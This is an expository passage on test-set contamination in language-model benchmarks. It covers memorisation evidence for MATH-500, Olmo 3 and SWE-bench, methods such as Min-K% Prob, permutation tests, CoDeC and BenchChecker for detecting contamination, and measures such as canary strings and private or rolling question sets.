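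AIME 2025 and this version of LiveMathBench came out after the Qwen2.5 models, so the zeros are what one would expect if the high rates came from memory. Minerva Math is older than the models, yet Qwen2.5 could complete almost none of it, so a model hasn't necessarily memorised a benchmark that is on the web.

These results are strong evidence that the model had seen much of MATH-500. It had probably seen more than 54.6% of the problems, because a model can remember a problem without being able to recite it. But the completion rates do not show how much this exposure raised the score. That depends on a, and nobody knows how well Qwen2.5 would have done on MATH-500 without the exposure.

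Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 on newly generated arithmetic problems, such as long sums of fractions and squares. Rewarding correct answers improved the model steadily, while random rewards produced no reliable gain. They concluded that random rewards had raised MATH-500 scores by helping the model recall answers it had memorised.

Their explanation relies on a limit that GRPO, the training method described earlier, places on how far a token's probability can move in one round. In their example, the new probability must be between 0.8 and 1.2 times the old one. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move as far as 0.4 or 0.6, and random rewards have little net effect. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit has any effect, so the net effect of random rewards is to raise the token's probability. Training therefore makes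 the model more likely to produce outputs that were already likely, including memorised answers.

This is plausible, but the two experiments differed in more than contamination. Arithmetic expressions are unlike competition problems, and the researchers gave partial credit for close answers on the arithmetic but not on MATH-500. The chat template, the standard wrapping for a conversation, also contributed to the original gain. The untrained model did much better without the template, and training with random rewards mostly brought it back to that higher level.

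### Duplicates in different words

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the published training data of Olmo 3 for semantic duplicates of benchmark items. They counted a training text as a duplicate if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the benchmark item. For example, one item in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning [1, [2, 3]] into [1, 2, 3]. The training data contained another function that did the same thing by a different method.

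The researchers searched 1% of the data from the first and largest stage of training, and all the data from the later stages. They converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the closest matches to each benchmark item and had a language model judge which were duplicates. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the items from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The reinforcement learning data also contained exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

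Standard filters, most of which look for long runs of identical text, would have missed nearly all the semantic duplicates. No filter tested removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs.

Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only part of the data and the judge missed some duplicates. But the judge also wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicates in a hand-checked sample. At that rate, an item with 100 candidates would have a more than 99% chance of at least one false match if the errors were independent. A second model rechecked the accepted pairs, which must have removed some of these errors, but even a low remaining error rate could inflate the 76% figure. A safer figure is 28.4%, the share of CodeForces items whose single closest match was a duplicate.

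The 100% figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems. Flattening a list is a standard exercise that any large collection of code will contain, and training a model to program on such a collection would inevitably expose it to most of MBPP's tasks.

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split three benchmarks in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark:

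| Benchmark and training | Before | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3% → 27.7% |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 66.0% | 87.5% | 87.9% | 28.3% → 29.8% |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1% → 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1% → 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3% → 49.2% |
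| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3% → 67.0% |

On MuSR, which tests reasoning about stories, the model improved about as much on items it had not seen as on those it had. This breaks the formula's assumption that exposure to some items leaves *a* unchanged. After training on exact copies, comparing the seen and unseen halves would show a difference of 0.6 points and suggest that contamination hardly mattered, although the model's score had risen by more than 21 points. A twin benchmark such as GSM1k could miss the same kind of gain.

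Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that the gain extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Training on texts that covered similar topics but were not duplicates gave no comparable gain, and on ZebraLogic it lowered accuracy to 22.9%. But the evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. The related benchmark for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored little better than chance on it, so it could hardly have shown an improvement in reasoning. Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP problems raised the score on the related benchmark by almost 12 points, which looks more like learning to program than shallow generalisation. The training examples also included worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, and Olmo 3 may have learned from them a better way to reason about stories like those in MuSR.

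In a further experiment, the researchers tried to match the amount of duplication in real training data. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given item. They then trained three models on 10,000 examples, including four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, and compared them with models trained on clean data:

| Model | Gain on seen items | Gain on unseen items |
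|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 points | 11.4 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 points | 9.9 points |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 points | 11.4 points |

Gains of this size would change most leaderboards, but this level of contamination was realistic only for a benchmark as heavily duplicated as MBPP. The researchers had found no natural duplicates of MuSR. In the experiment, duplicates of one small benchmark made up 5% of the training data, and the models went through that data ten times. For Olmo 3, more than half of the gain on unseen items arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

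### When models forget

Seeing test questions early in training may not raise a model's final score. Research on a model called Chinchilla suggested training on about 20 tokens per parameter, but developers now often use more than ten times that amount. Bordt and colleagues found that this extra training can erase the effect of contamination. When a model with 124 million parameters trained on twice the Chinchilla amount, seeing questions 12 times raised its accuracy on them by 18 percentage points. At 15 times the Chinchilla amount, the same number of repetitions had no measurable effect.

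Another experiment concentrated the benchmark questions in an early part of training. After further training on five times the Chinchilla-optimal amount of new text, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. When the further training instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, the model kept some of its advantage on the questions it had seen.

The researchers also tested OLMo-7B, a predecessor of Olmo 3 that is much larger than the models they had trained from scratch. They took a partly trained version and showed it the questions from four benchmarks four times each, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared. On two of the benchmarks, scores were still inflated by about two points.

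One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a routine part of training that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every step. If γ is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay, each step multiplies the contribution of earlier updates by 1 − γλ. With γ = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, for example, the factor is 0.99997, so after 100,000 steps an update keeps about 5% of its original size. In the experiments, models forgot even faster. Bordt and colleagues used the calculation to estimate that Llama 3 405B had probably forgotten the first 10% of its training data, but they could not test this directly on such a large model.

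Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) later found a similar effect when models have to write out full solutions. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on data that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. Scores barely changed with up to about ten copies but rose sharply with about 100. Training on more new text weakened the effect.

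Unlike Spiesberger and colleagues, they found that contamination raised scores only on the exact items. When they reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the contaminated models solved almost none. This does not refute the evidence for shallow generalisation, because the models were far too small to do competition mathematics and solved almost none of the original problems without contamination. A model needs some skill in a subject to learn a method from a worked example rather than only memorise the text.

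A model has less chance to forget benchmark questions it sees late in training. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning come at the end, with little new text afterwards, and the copies of ZebraLogic in Olmo 3's data were in the reinforcement learning stage. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a Qwen2.5 model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% when it was fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples instead. Contamination raised the score on AIME 2025 from 21.7% to 40.0% but did not change the score on AMC. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%, higher than either, so a high score alone does not show whether the training data included the benchmarks.

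### Why a lower score on a newer benchmark proves little

When a model does well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, people often conclude that contamination must explain the difference, without checking for it. The move from SWE-bench Verified to SWE-bench Pro is a good test case. In August 2025, the best score on Verified was 74.9%. Scale AI's paper on SWE-bench Pro, published that September, reported a best score of 43.6% on the public tasks, about 31 points lower.

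Let a₁ be the true accuracy on unseen problems as hard as Verified's, and a₂ the true accuracy on SWE-bench Pro. If only Verified is contaminated and the tests are equally good, the fall has two parts:

fall = (a₁ − a₂) + c(b − a₁)

The first part comes from the difference in difficulty and the second from contamination. If the benchmarks were equally hard, a₁ would be 43.6%, and a model that solved everything it had seen would need to have seen 55% of Verified to reach 74.9%. If a₁ were 74.9%, difficulty would account for the whole drop. The two scores are consistent with either case. Separating the effects of difficulty and contamination would require matching the benchmarks' difficulty, as Zhang and colleagues did for GSM1k.

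SWE-bench Pro is deliberately harder than SWE-bench Verified. In Verified, 161 of the 500 problems need a change of only one or two lines, whereas SWE-bench Pro leaves out such small edits and typically requires changes to several files. Epoch AI notes that a human engineer could fix most Verified problems in under an hour, while SWE-bench Pro tasks may take hours or days. Verified uses only Python, and SWE-bench Pro covers several programming languages. The two benchmarks also have different faults in their tests.

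Later scores are also consistent with SWE-bench Pro being much harder than Verified. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks later reached 80.3%, about the same as on Verified. If the tasks were simply hard, better models could explain the rise. But the tasks are public, so contamination of SWE-bench Pro may also have contributed.

Contamination probably inflated scores on Verified more than on SWE-bench Pro. When OpenAI probed models from three developers, each could reproduce details of some of Verified's tasks or their solutions. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro, where no model could recite a complete gold patch. This is much better evidence than the fall in scores, although it doesn't show how much contamination inflated them.

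Even within one benchmark, it can be hard to tell contamination from a difference in difficulty. SWE-bench Pro also has a private set of 276 tasks from the code of start-up companies. GPT-5 scored 41.8% on the public tasks and 15.7% on these. Scale's researchers took the low scores as a sign of how difficult company code is, but contamination could also explain the gap, since the private code is much less likely to be in training data. Different test settings may also have contributed. A better comparison would use another 858 private tasks that Scale has set aside, which come from different projects but resemble the public ones.

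## Detecting contamination in a finished model

A developer can check whether a model was trained on a benchmark by searching the training data. Outsiders seldom can, because few developers publish that data, so they have to look for signs in the model's behaviour. With an open model, they can read the probability it gives to each token, but many commercial models return only text. The evidence becomes more indirect as access decreases, and no single method detects every kind of contamination, as the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out.

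### Searching the training data

The usual search looks for runs of identical words. A program splits a benchmark item into all its sequences of n consecutive words, looks each one up in the training data and calculates

coverage = sequences found in the training data / all sequences in the item

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) treats a test item as suspicious if its coverage, the share of its eight-word sequences that also appear in the training data, is above 80%. The item "A shop has 48 boxes of 25 pencils. How many pencils is that?" has 13 words and therefore six such sequences. If the training data contain the same text, all six match. If the training data have "crates" instead of "boxes", only the last sequence matches, and coverage falls to 17%.

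Surface matching can therefore miss a paraphrase that changes a word here and there, and it misses translations completely. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) lists translations among the forms that surface matching has trouble catching. This is also why the filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tested missed nearly all the semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's training data. Matching shorter sequences would catch more paraphrases but also more unrelated text.

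Overlap between a benchmark and a model's training data can also cause false alarms. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, give the example of SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Any training data that includes Wikipedia will overlap heavily with SQuAD, even if it contains none of the questions. Searching for the questions and answers separately from the passages would avoid this.

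Outsiders also have to trust the developer's search. Oren and colleagues note that some developers' filters have failed because of bugs and others covered only a few benchmarks.

### The least likely words

An auditor who can read a model's token probabilities can feed it a benchmark item and see how well it predicted each token. Models tend to predict text from their training data better than other text, but they also predict easy text well. Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the tokens the model found least likely. Their hypothesis is that unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, and that seen text contains fewer. The method, Min-K% Prob, has four steps:

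1. Record the log-probability of each token, given the tokens before it.
2. Keep the k% of tokens with the lowest probabilities. Shi and colleagues use k = 20.
3. Average the log-probabilities of those tokens.
4. Flag the text as seen if the average is above a threshold.

If E is the number of tokens kept, the score is

Min-K% Prob = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where the sum covers only those tokens. In a text of ten tokens, k = 20 keeps two. If the model gave them probabilities of 0.01 and 0.05, the score is (−4.6 − 3.0)/2 = −3.8. If it had seen the text and gave them 0.2 and 0.3, the score would be (−1.6 − 1.2)/2 = −1.4. A threshold of −2.5 would separate the two.

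Researchers usually rate such methods by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 over five models, compared with 0.67 for a method that averages over all the tokens. Min-K% Prob worked better on long texts than on short ones, so it is less suited to benchmarks made up of short questions.

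Even 0.72 probably overstates how well the method works. Shi and colleagues used Wikipedia pages about events, taking pages created before 2017 as seen texts and pages created from 2023 on as unseen texts. A program could separate many of these pages by searching for the string "2023", without consulting the model. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) identifies this weakness in several tests of such methods.

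The difference in dates also affects the model's probabilities. A model trained in 2022 will assign a lower probability to a page about a 2023 election because the candidates and results weren't in its training data. It could assign a high probability to a page about a 2014 election without having trained on that page, because the names appear in thousands of other pages it trained on. Researchers call this problem distribution shift. The seen and unseen texts differ in some way besides whether the model trained on them, and the method may be detecting that other difference.

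Min-K% Prob has done worse in some later tests. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on six bug-fixing benchmarks and got results close to guessing. Many patches are too small to affect the score much. One patch in SWE-bench Verified changes a single value from `1` to `right`, and the probability-based methods scored the old and new versions almost the same.

*Pretraining Data Detection for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the method also tends to wrongly flag unseen texts made up of common words, which are frequent in grade-school word problems. Choosing the threshold adds another risk, because it requires texts already known to be in or out of the training data. To set one for GPT-3, Shi and colleagues used 50 books that ChatGPT was known to have memorised and 50 first published in 2023, so the two groups again differ in date.

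### The published order

Oren and colleagues found a way to avoid both problems, by comparing a benchmark only with itself. A benchmark's published file lists its items in a particular order. A model that trained on the file may have learned which item follows which, and will then give the published order a higher probability than other orders. The basic test works like this:

1. Join the items in their published order and record the log-probability of the whole text.
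2. Shuffle the items and record the log-probability again, m times in all.
3. Count the shuffled versions that the model finds more likely than the published one. Call this number h.
4. Calculate p = (h + 1) / (m + 1).

If the benchmark's makers put the items in random order and the model never saw the file, the published order is one more random shuffle. With 99 other shuffles, each of the 100 orders is equally likely to rank first, so the published one has a 1 in 100 chance of doing so and giving a p-value of 0.01. An auditor who flags a model whenever p is 0.05 or less will therefore wrongly flag at most 5% of clean models. This holds however easy or common the text is, because every version contains the same items.

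With m shuffles, the smallest possible p is 1/(m + 1), so very strong evidence would require a huge number of shuffles. The main version of the test instead splits the benchmark into about 50 blocks of neighbouring items. Within each block, it subtracts the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. A t-test then checks whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This makes the guarantee approximate, but p can be far smaller for the same amount of computing.

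To test the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text and ten benchmark files. The test detected all seven files that appeared at least ten times in the training data and none of the three that appeared once. Further runs showed that the detection limit was around four copies. Experiments by Bordt and colleagues showed that exposure near that limit is not always harmless.

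They then tested four public models, including Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions. In about 30 tests of clean models, at least one value that low would appear by chance about 3% of the time, so the researchers treated it as borderline.

The test can give false alarms if the published order wasn't random. A file might be sorted by topic or keep near-identical questions together, and a model can assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having been trained on it. On 14 of MMLU's 57 files, the test flagged models that could not have been trained on them, such as GPT-2, which is older than MMLU. Makers of new benchmarks can prevent these false alarms by shuffling the items before publishing them.

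The test detects contamination only if the model trained on the file itself, in its published order. It would miss questions scattered across web forums, paraphrases, and a copy whose items the developer shuffled before training, because a model can't learn that order from any of these. A low p-value also doesn't indicate how many of the items affected the score.

### Examples that help or hurt

A model usually predicts a text better after reading similar texts. If it has already memorised them, though, more examples have little to teach it and may disturb what it remembers. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, a paper from NVIDIA presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, turned this into a test called CoDeC:

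1. Record the average log-probability of the tokens in a benchmark item x.
2. Put another item from the same benchmark in front of x and record the average for x again.
3. Subtract the first average from the second to get Δ(x).
4. Repeat for the other items. The contamination score is the share of items for which Δ(x) is negative.

If the added example lowers the model's confidence on 850 of 1,000 items, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues regard scores above 80% as strong evidence of contamination, scores below 60% as no evidence and those in between as ambiguous. About 100 items are enough for a stable score.

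In a test on 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.785 for Min-K% Prob. These figures are for whole datasets, so they don't mean that CoDeC can tell whether a model has seen a particular question.

The test was also easier than a real audit because the seen and unseen datasets differed in much more than whether the model had seen them. The seen datasets were mostly large collections such as Wikipedia and GitHub code. The unseen ones included recent benchmarks, a system log from the researchers' own computer and an internal chat channel. Among the unseen datasets, product reviews, news articles and a memoir scored highest, and these kinds of text are common in training data.

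Zawalski and colleagues accept that a high CoDeC score doesn't prove that a model trained on the dataset itself. When they trained a model on some MMLU questions, its CoDeC score also became high on MMLU questions it had not seen. This isn't entirely a fault when judging a benchmark score, since training on close imitations of a benchmark can raise that score too. But it means a high CoDeC score can't support an accusation that a developer trained on the test questions.

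CoDeC can also fail for reasons unrelated to contamination. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat and reasoning had made it bad at continuing a text. Its confidence fell even when the added example was identical to the text being scored. Conversely, adding labels such as "Question:" lowers scores on data that a model saw in training. Larger models also tend to score lower, which the researchers attribute to less reliance on memorisation. They recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and looking for outliers.

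### When the model returns only text

Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) adapted CoDeC for models that don't reveal probabilities in *Uncovering the Tells*. They give the model the start of a text, with and without examples from the same dataset, and check whether it predicts the next token correctly. The text was probably new to the model if the examples correct wrong predictions, and probably familiar if they make correct predictions wrong. Most predictions don't change, so the method checks only 16 positions per text, chosen because the same words occur in the examples. Auditing 100 texts takes at most 2 × 16 × 100 = 3,200 requests.

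On 11 open models, this version had an average AUC of 0.952, almost as good as CoDeC's 0.961. It did much worse on commercial systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 usually replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and produced the right token at only about 1% of positions. Two DeepSeek models and Kimi K2.6 did continue the text, but their scores on older benchmarks were close to those on material from 2026. Lau and colleagues suggest that capable models already predict familiar kinds of text so well that examples barely change their predictions.

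A more direct approach is to ask the model to recite the benchmark. OpenAI did this for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, alongside its audit of the tests. It used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2 (in its chat version), Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For every task, GPT-5 received the task's ID, the issue, the gold patch and the tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details from the other model. It could change that model's instructions, the question and the opening words of the reply, and adjust its approach after each answer.

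After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task the target had produced, from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 knew the gold patch, so it could have given the answer away in its questions. For each strong case, a second judge checked that it had not revealed too much. People then reviewed the strong examples that OpenAI published:

| Target | What the question revealed | What the target recalled |
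|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | The task ID and part of a sentence about a login function that queries a database when there is no username | The file, the function and the exact new condition, including a check for a missing password |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | The task ID and the behaviour that the patch stopped | The file, the function, a comment word for word and the four lines of code that the patch removed |
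| Gemini 3 Flash | The task ID | Details of the issue and the gold patch, which changes `$` to `\Z` in two rules for valid usernames |

Gemini's answer is the most convincing evidence that a model had seen the solution, because nobody could work out a change to username rules from an ID. GPT-5.2 could have guessed the check for a missing username from the hint, but the hint did not mention passwords. Claude's answer is weaker evidence. The lines it recited were in the project's public code before the repair, and the question had already described what the repair stopped, so Claude may have memorized only the old code.

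The examples are good evidence that the models had seen at least some of the tasks, but they do not show how much this raised the scores. A model that can recite the change from `$` to `\Z` might have found it anyway, since the fix is small and the bug is clearly described. OpenAI also did not publish how many strong cases it found for each model, so the share of the benchmark that each model had seen is unknown.

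It also did not report a probe of tasks written after the models' training, which would have measured how often the method raises a false alarm. The same probe's milder results on SWE-bench Pro partly fill this gap. If GPT-5 had routinely leaked the answers without the judge catching it, complete gold patches should have turned up there too.

A failed probe is weak evidence that a model is uncontaminated. As Wu and colleagues point out, a model can remember the idea behind a repair and write it in different code. It can also produce a matching patch by reasoning from the issue. Wu and colleagues therefore look for indirect evidence in two stages.

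Their tool, BenchChecker, first tests whether the model knows the software project. It finds passages that recur in the project's code and lead up to a rare word that is hard to guess, and asks the model to continue them. If a model that had never seen the project would get each word right with probability P₀, the chance of at least k hits in n tries is

p = Σ (from i = k to n) C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

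where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i tries out of n. With P₀ = 0.1, for example, seven hits in 20 tries would happen by chance only about 0.2% of the time. The formula assumes that the tries are independent, so the tool removes near-duplicate passages.

BenchChecker then checks whether the gold patch was in the project's public code by the model's training cutoff. On three open models and six benchmarks, its AUC was around 0.9, with a false alarm rate of 10% or less. But this second stage does not use the model, and all or nearly all the projects in most of these benchmarks were in the training data. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from tracing the code's history. The tool is good at identifying solutions that a model could easily have seen, but it would wrongly flag a model whose developer had removed them before training.

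### How the methods do in realistic audits

Most of these methods did well in their developers' own tests. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods under conditions closer to a real audit, with 25 models and datasets about the size of a benchmark. Only 201 of the 335 results (60%) were correct.

Besides CoDeC, they tested two forms of dataset inference. The standard form combines several weak signals, such as a text's average log-probability and a version of Min-K% Prob. It then tests whether the suspect texts look more familiar to the model than a set it is known not to have seen. The post-hoc form is for auditors who have no such set. It trains a small model to write artificial endings for the suspect texts and uses those for comparison. Adding up the study's results by method gives:

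| Models and data | Dataset inference | Post-hoc form | CoDeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia models, parts of a training corpus | 28 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 16 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 models, benchmarks | 12 of 18 | 13 of 15 | 9 of 18 |
| Medical models, medical exam questions | 18 of 28 | Not tested | 11 of 28 |
| Polish-language models, fine-tuning data | 47 of 66 | Not tested | 35 of 66 |
| Total | 105 of 144 (73%) | 25 of 47 (53%) | 71 of 144 (49%) |

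The OLMo 2 results are worse than they look. Many benchmarks have a training split that developers may use and a test split for measuring the result. OLMo 2 had trained on the training split of GSM8K but on neither split of MMLU or DROP, a reading test. Always answering "not seen" would have been right in 15 of the 18 cases, more than either dataset inference or CoDeC got right. The post-hoc form did well mainly because it answered "not seen" in all but one case.

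Dataset inference flagged the training splits of MMLU and DROP for all three sizes of OLMo 2, although the models had seen neither. Distribution shift probably caused these false alarms. The auditors used the test splits for comparison, and the two splits of a benchmark can differ in difficulty or style. If the questions in the training split are easier, a model will predict them better, and the method will wrongly flag the split as seen. The method raised no false alarms on the Pythia models, where the seen and unseen texts were closely matched.

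The post-hoc form failed on the Pythia models because a benchmark contains too little text. The small model had only 2,000 documents per dataset to learn from, and its endings were so unnatural that a program could usually tell them from real ones without using the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used endings from a model trained on nearly all the available text, correct results rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

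On the Pythia models, CoDeC gave high scores to both the training and the test parts of the same collection, so it was right exactly half the time. This matters for benchmarks such as GSM8K because a developer may legitimately train on the training split, and CoDeC could not reliably distinguish that from training on the test questions.

Zarzecki and colleagues ran the methods with default settings, so tuning might improve the results. They also counted CoDeC's ambiguous scores as failures. They conclude that statistical tests can't yet replace open records of what a model trained on.

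A negative result from these methods is hard to interpret. When the researchers tested commercial developers' open models, dataset inference did not flag Google's Gemma 3 models on the GSM8K training split, and CoDeC gave them fairly low scores. The researchers infer that the models had probably not trained on that split. But dataset inference also failed to flag one set of medical exam questions for all seven medical models, though all of them had trained on those questions.

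"No evidence of contamination" can mean that the benchmark is clean or that the test is too weak. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, propose estimating a test's strength before running it. Let m be the number of items, and let e be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen items, divided by the standard deviation for unseen ones. For a test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of success, the smallest share of seen items that it can detect is roughly

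2.49 / (e√m)

Suppose e = 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a seen item then scores higher than an unseen one about 64% of the time. With 1,000 items, the test could detect contamination once the model had seen about 16% of them. With the 30 problems from one year of AIME, the model would need to have seen about 91% of them, so a model that had seen half would probably pass.

These figures are only a guide. In Shihab and colleagues' experiments, the formula was unreliable for small numbers of items. Estimating e also requires seen and unseen items that are alike in every other way. Training after a model's exposure to a benchmark can also weaken the evidence.

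## Keeping test questions unseen and scores open to checking

Nobody can reliably tell from a finished model which questions it was trained on, so benchmark makers try to keep the questions out of training data. Most of their methods make the benchmark harder for outsiders to check or its scores harder to compare over time.

### Canary strings and encrypted files

The easiest precaution is a canary string, a long random code that a benchmark's makers put in each of its files. *Reasons to care about canary strings*, a forum post, traces the practice to BIG-bench, a collection of language tasks from 2022. Developers were supposed to search their training data for the code and drop every document that contained it, including discussions of the benchmark.

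This works only if developers run the search and everyone who copies the questions also copies the code. Someone who posts a question on a forum will probably leave the code out. Developers can also search for the text of the questions, which catches copies without the code but misses most paraphrases. Users have gotten several models, including Llama 3.1 405B, to reproduce BIG-bench's code, so some documents containing it evidently reached the training data. Those documents may only have discussed the benchmark, so the models may not have seen its tasks.

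Makers can also encrypt the file and publish the password beside it. Web crawlers then collect unreadable text, but any researcher can still open the file. The protection ends when someone posts a decrypted copy. Unlike keeping the questions secret, both methods let reviewers check for errors.

### Private questions and who can check them

Keeping a benchmark's questions off the web prevents them from leaking there, but testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers, so even a private set requires some trust. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for mistakes. Outside researchers found the faults in MMLU and many of those in Humanity's Last Exam because they could read the questions. All but twelve of FrontierMath's problems are private, and the revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems came about a year and a half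 after the benchmark was announced.

A small random sample might have given an earlier warning. The revision affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so ten problems drawn at random would have included about four affected ones, with about a 0.4% chance (0.57¹⁰) of including none. Reviewers would still have had to spot the errors, which is hard in problems this difficult. Benchmark makers may also choose their best-checked problems as public examples, and those are a poor guide to the rest.

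OpenAI's role makes an outside audit of FrontierMath even harder. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems. It has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 problems whose solutions it was not to receive. Epoch AI can test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the private problems to anyone else. Even a confidential audit would therefore need OpenAI's consent, although OpenAI's own models are ranked on the benchmark.

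Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and got it only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, while other models had solved less than 2% (Fortune, 2025). Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying for them. Commenters on the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* objected that only a verbal agreement restricted how OpenAI could use the problems, and wanted a written one.

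Problems that Epoch AI holds back offer some evidence of whether this access has helped OpenAI's models. In the original Tier 4, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private problems with their solutions, and Epoch AI held back the other 20. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems over two runs, five of them from the held-out set. That is 25% of the held-out problems and 11% of those OpenAI had, the opposite of what one would expect if the model had learned the solutions. But the 14-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, so a small advantage from access remains possible. The comparison also assumes that the two groups are equally hard.

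Humanity's Last Exam also has a private set of questions, meant for checking whether models have overfitted to the public ones. But Phan and colleagues say on its leaderboard that they do not currently report results on the private set. A held-out question can no longer reveal overfitting once it is published, and in September 2026 the makers moved some of theirs into HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version, to replace easy questions.

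Benchmark makers could let outsiders do part of an audit without revealing any questions. If they published every model's score on each question, identifying the questions only by code number, outsiders could calculate the item-total correlations that Truong and colleagues used to find suspicious questions. The makers would then know which private questions to recheck, although the method misses some faults.

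Another solution is to ask questions whose answers nobody knows. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a public set of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The set has no answer key that could leak or contain errors, although a mistake in translating a problem into Lean would make scores unreliable in a similar way. In the first run, GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models solved none.

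The problems lose this protection as people and AI systems solve them. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 had been solved, but Epoch AI noted that every model it had tested had a knowledge cutoff of June or earlier, before any of the 17 was solved. When it tests later models, it plans to drop the problems solved before those models' training data ended and compare all models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would leave 51 problems.

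A model could find a proof and still fail the test, because the format also requires a Lean proof. An OpenAI model's solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because one result it relied on was missing from Lean's library.

### Questions newer than the model

A benchmark can instead keep replacing its questions with ones written after a model's training data ends. LiveBench regularly adds questions based on recent material, such as mathematics competitions and news articles. LiveCodeBench does the same for programming. Ganhotra describes how LiveCodeBench groups problems by date, which lets a tester score a model only on problems that appeared after the model's training cutoff.

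The dates also allow a before-and-after comparison. *A Natural Experiment on LLM Data Contamination in Code Generation*, an early study of GPT models, used problems from Codeforces and Project Euler, a site of mathematical programming puzzles. Pass rates varied with a problem's release date and its popularity on GitHub, which the researchers took as strong evidence of contamination. The link with popularity is useful because changes in difficulty over time can't easily explain it, although popular problems might be easier.

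As with the move to SWE-bench Pro, a fall in accuracy on newer problems may only mean that they are harder. An older model can help to separate the two effects if its training ended before either group of problems appeared. In this invented example, both groups are new to the older model:

| Model | Training data ends | Problems from January–June 2025 | Problems from July–December 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
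| Older | December 2024 | 50% | 44% | 6 points |
| Newer | June 2025 | 70% | 55% | 15 points |

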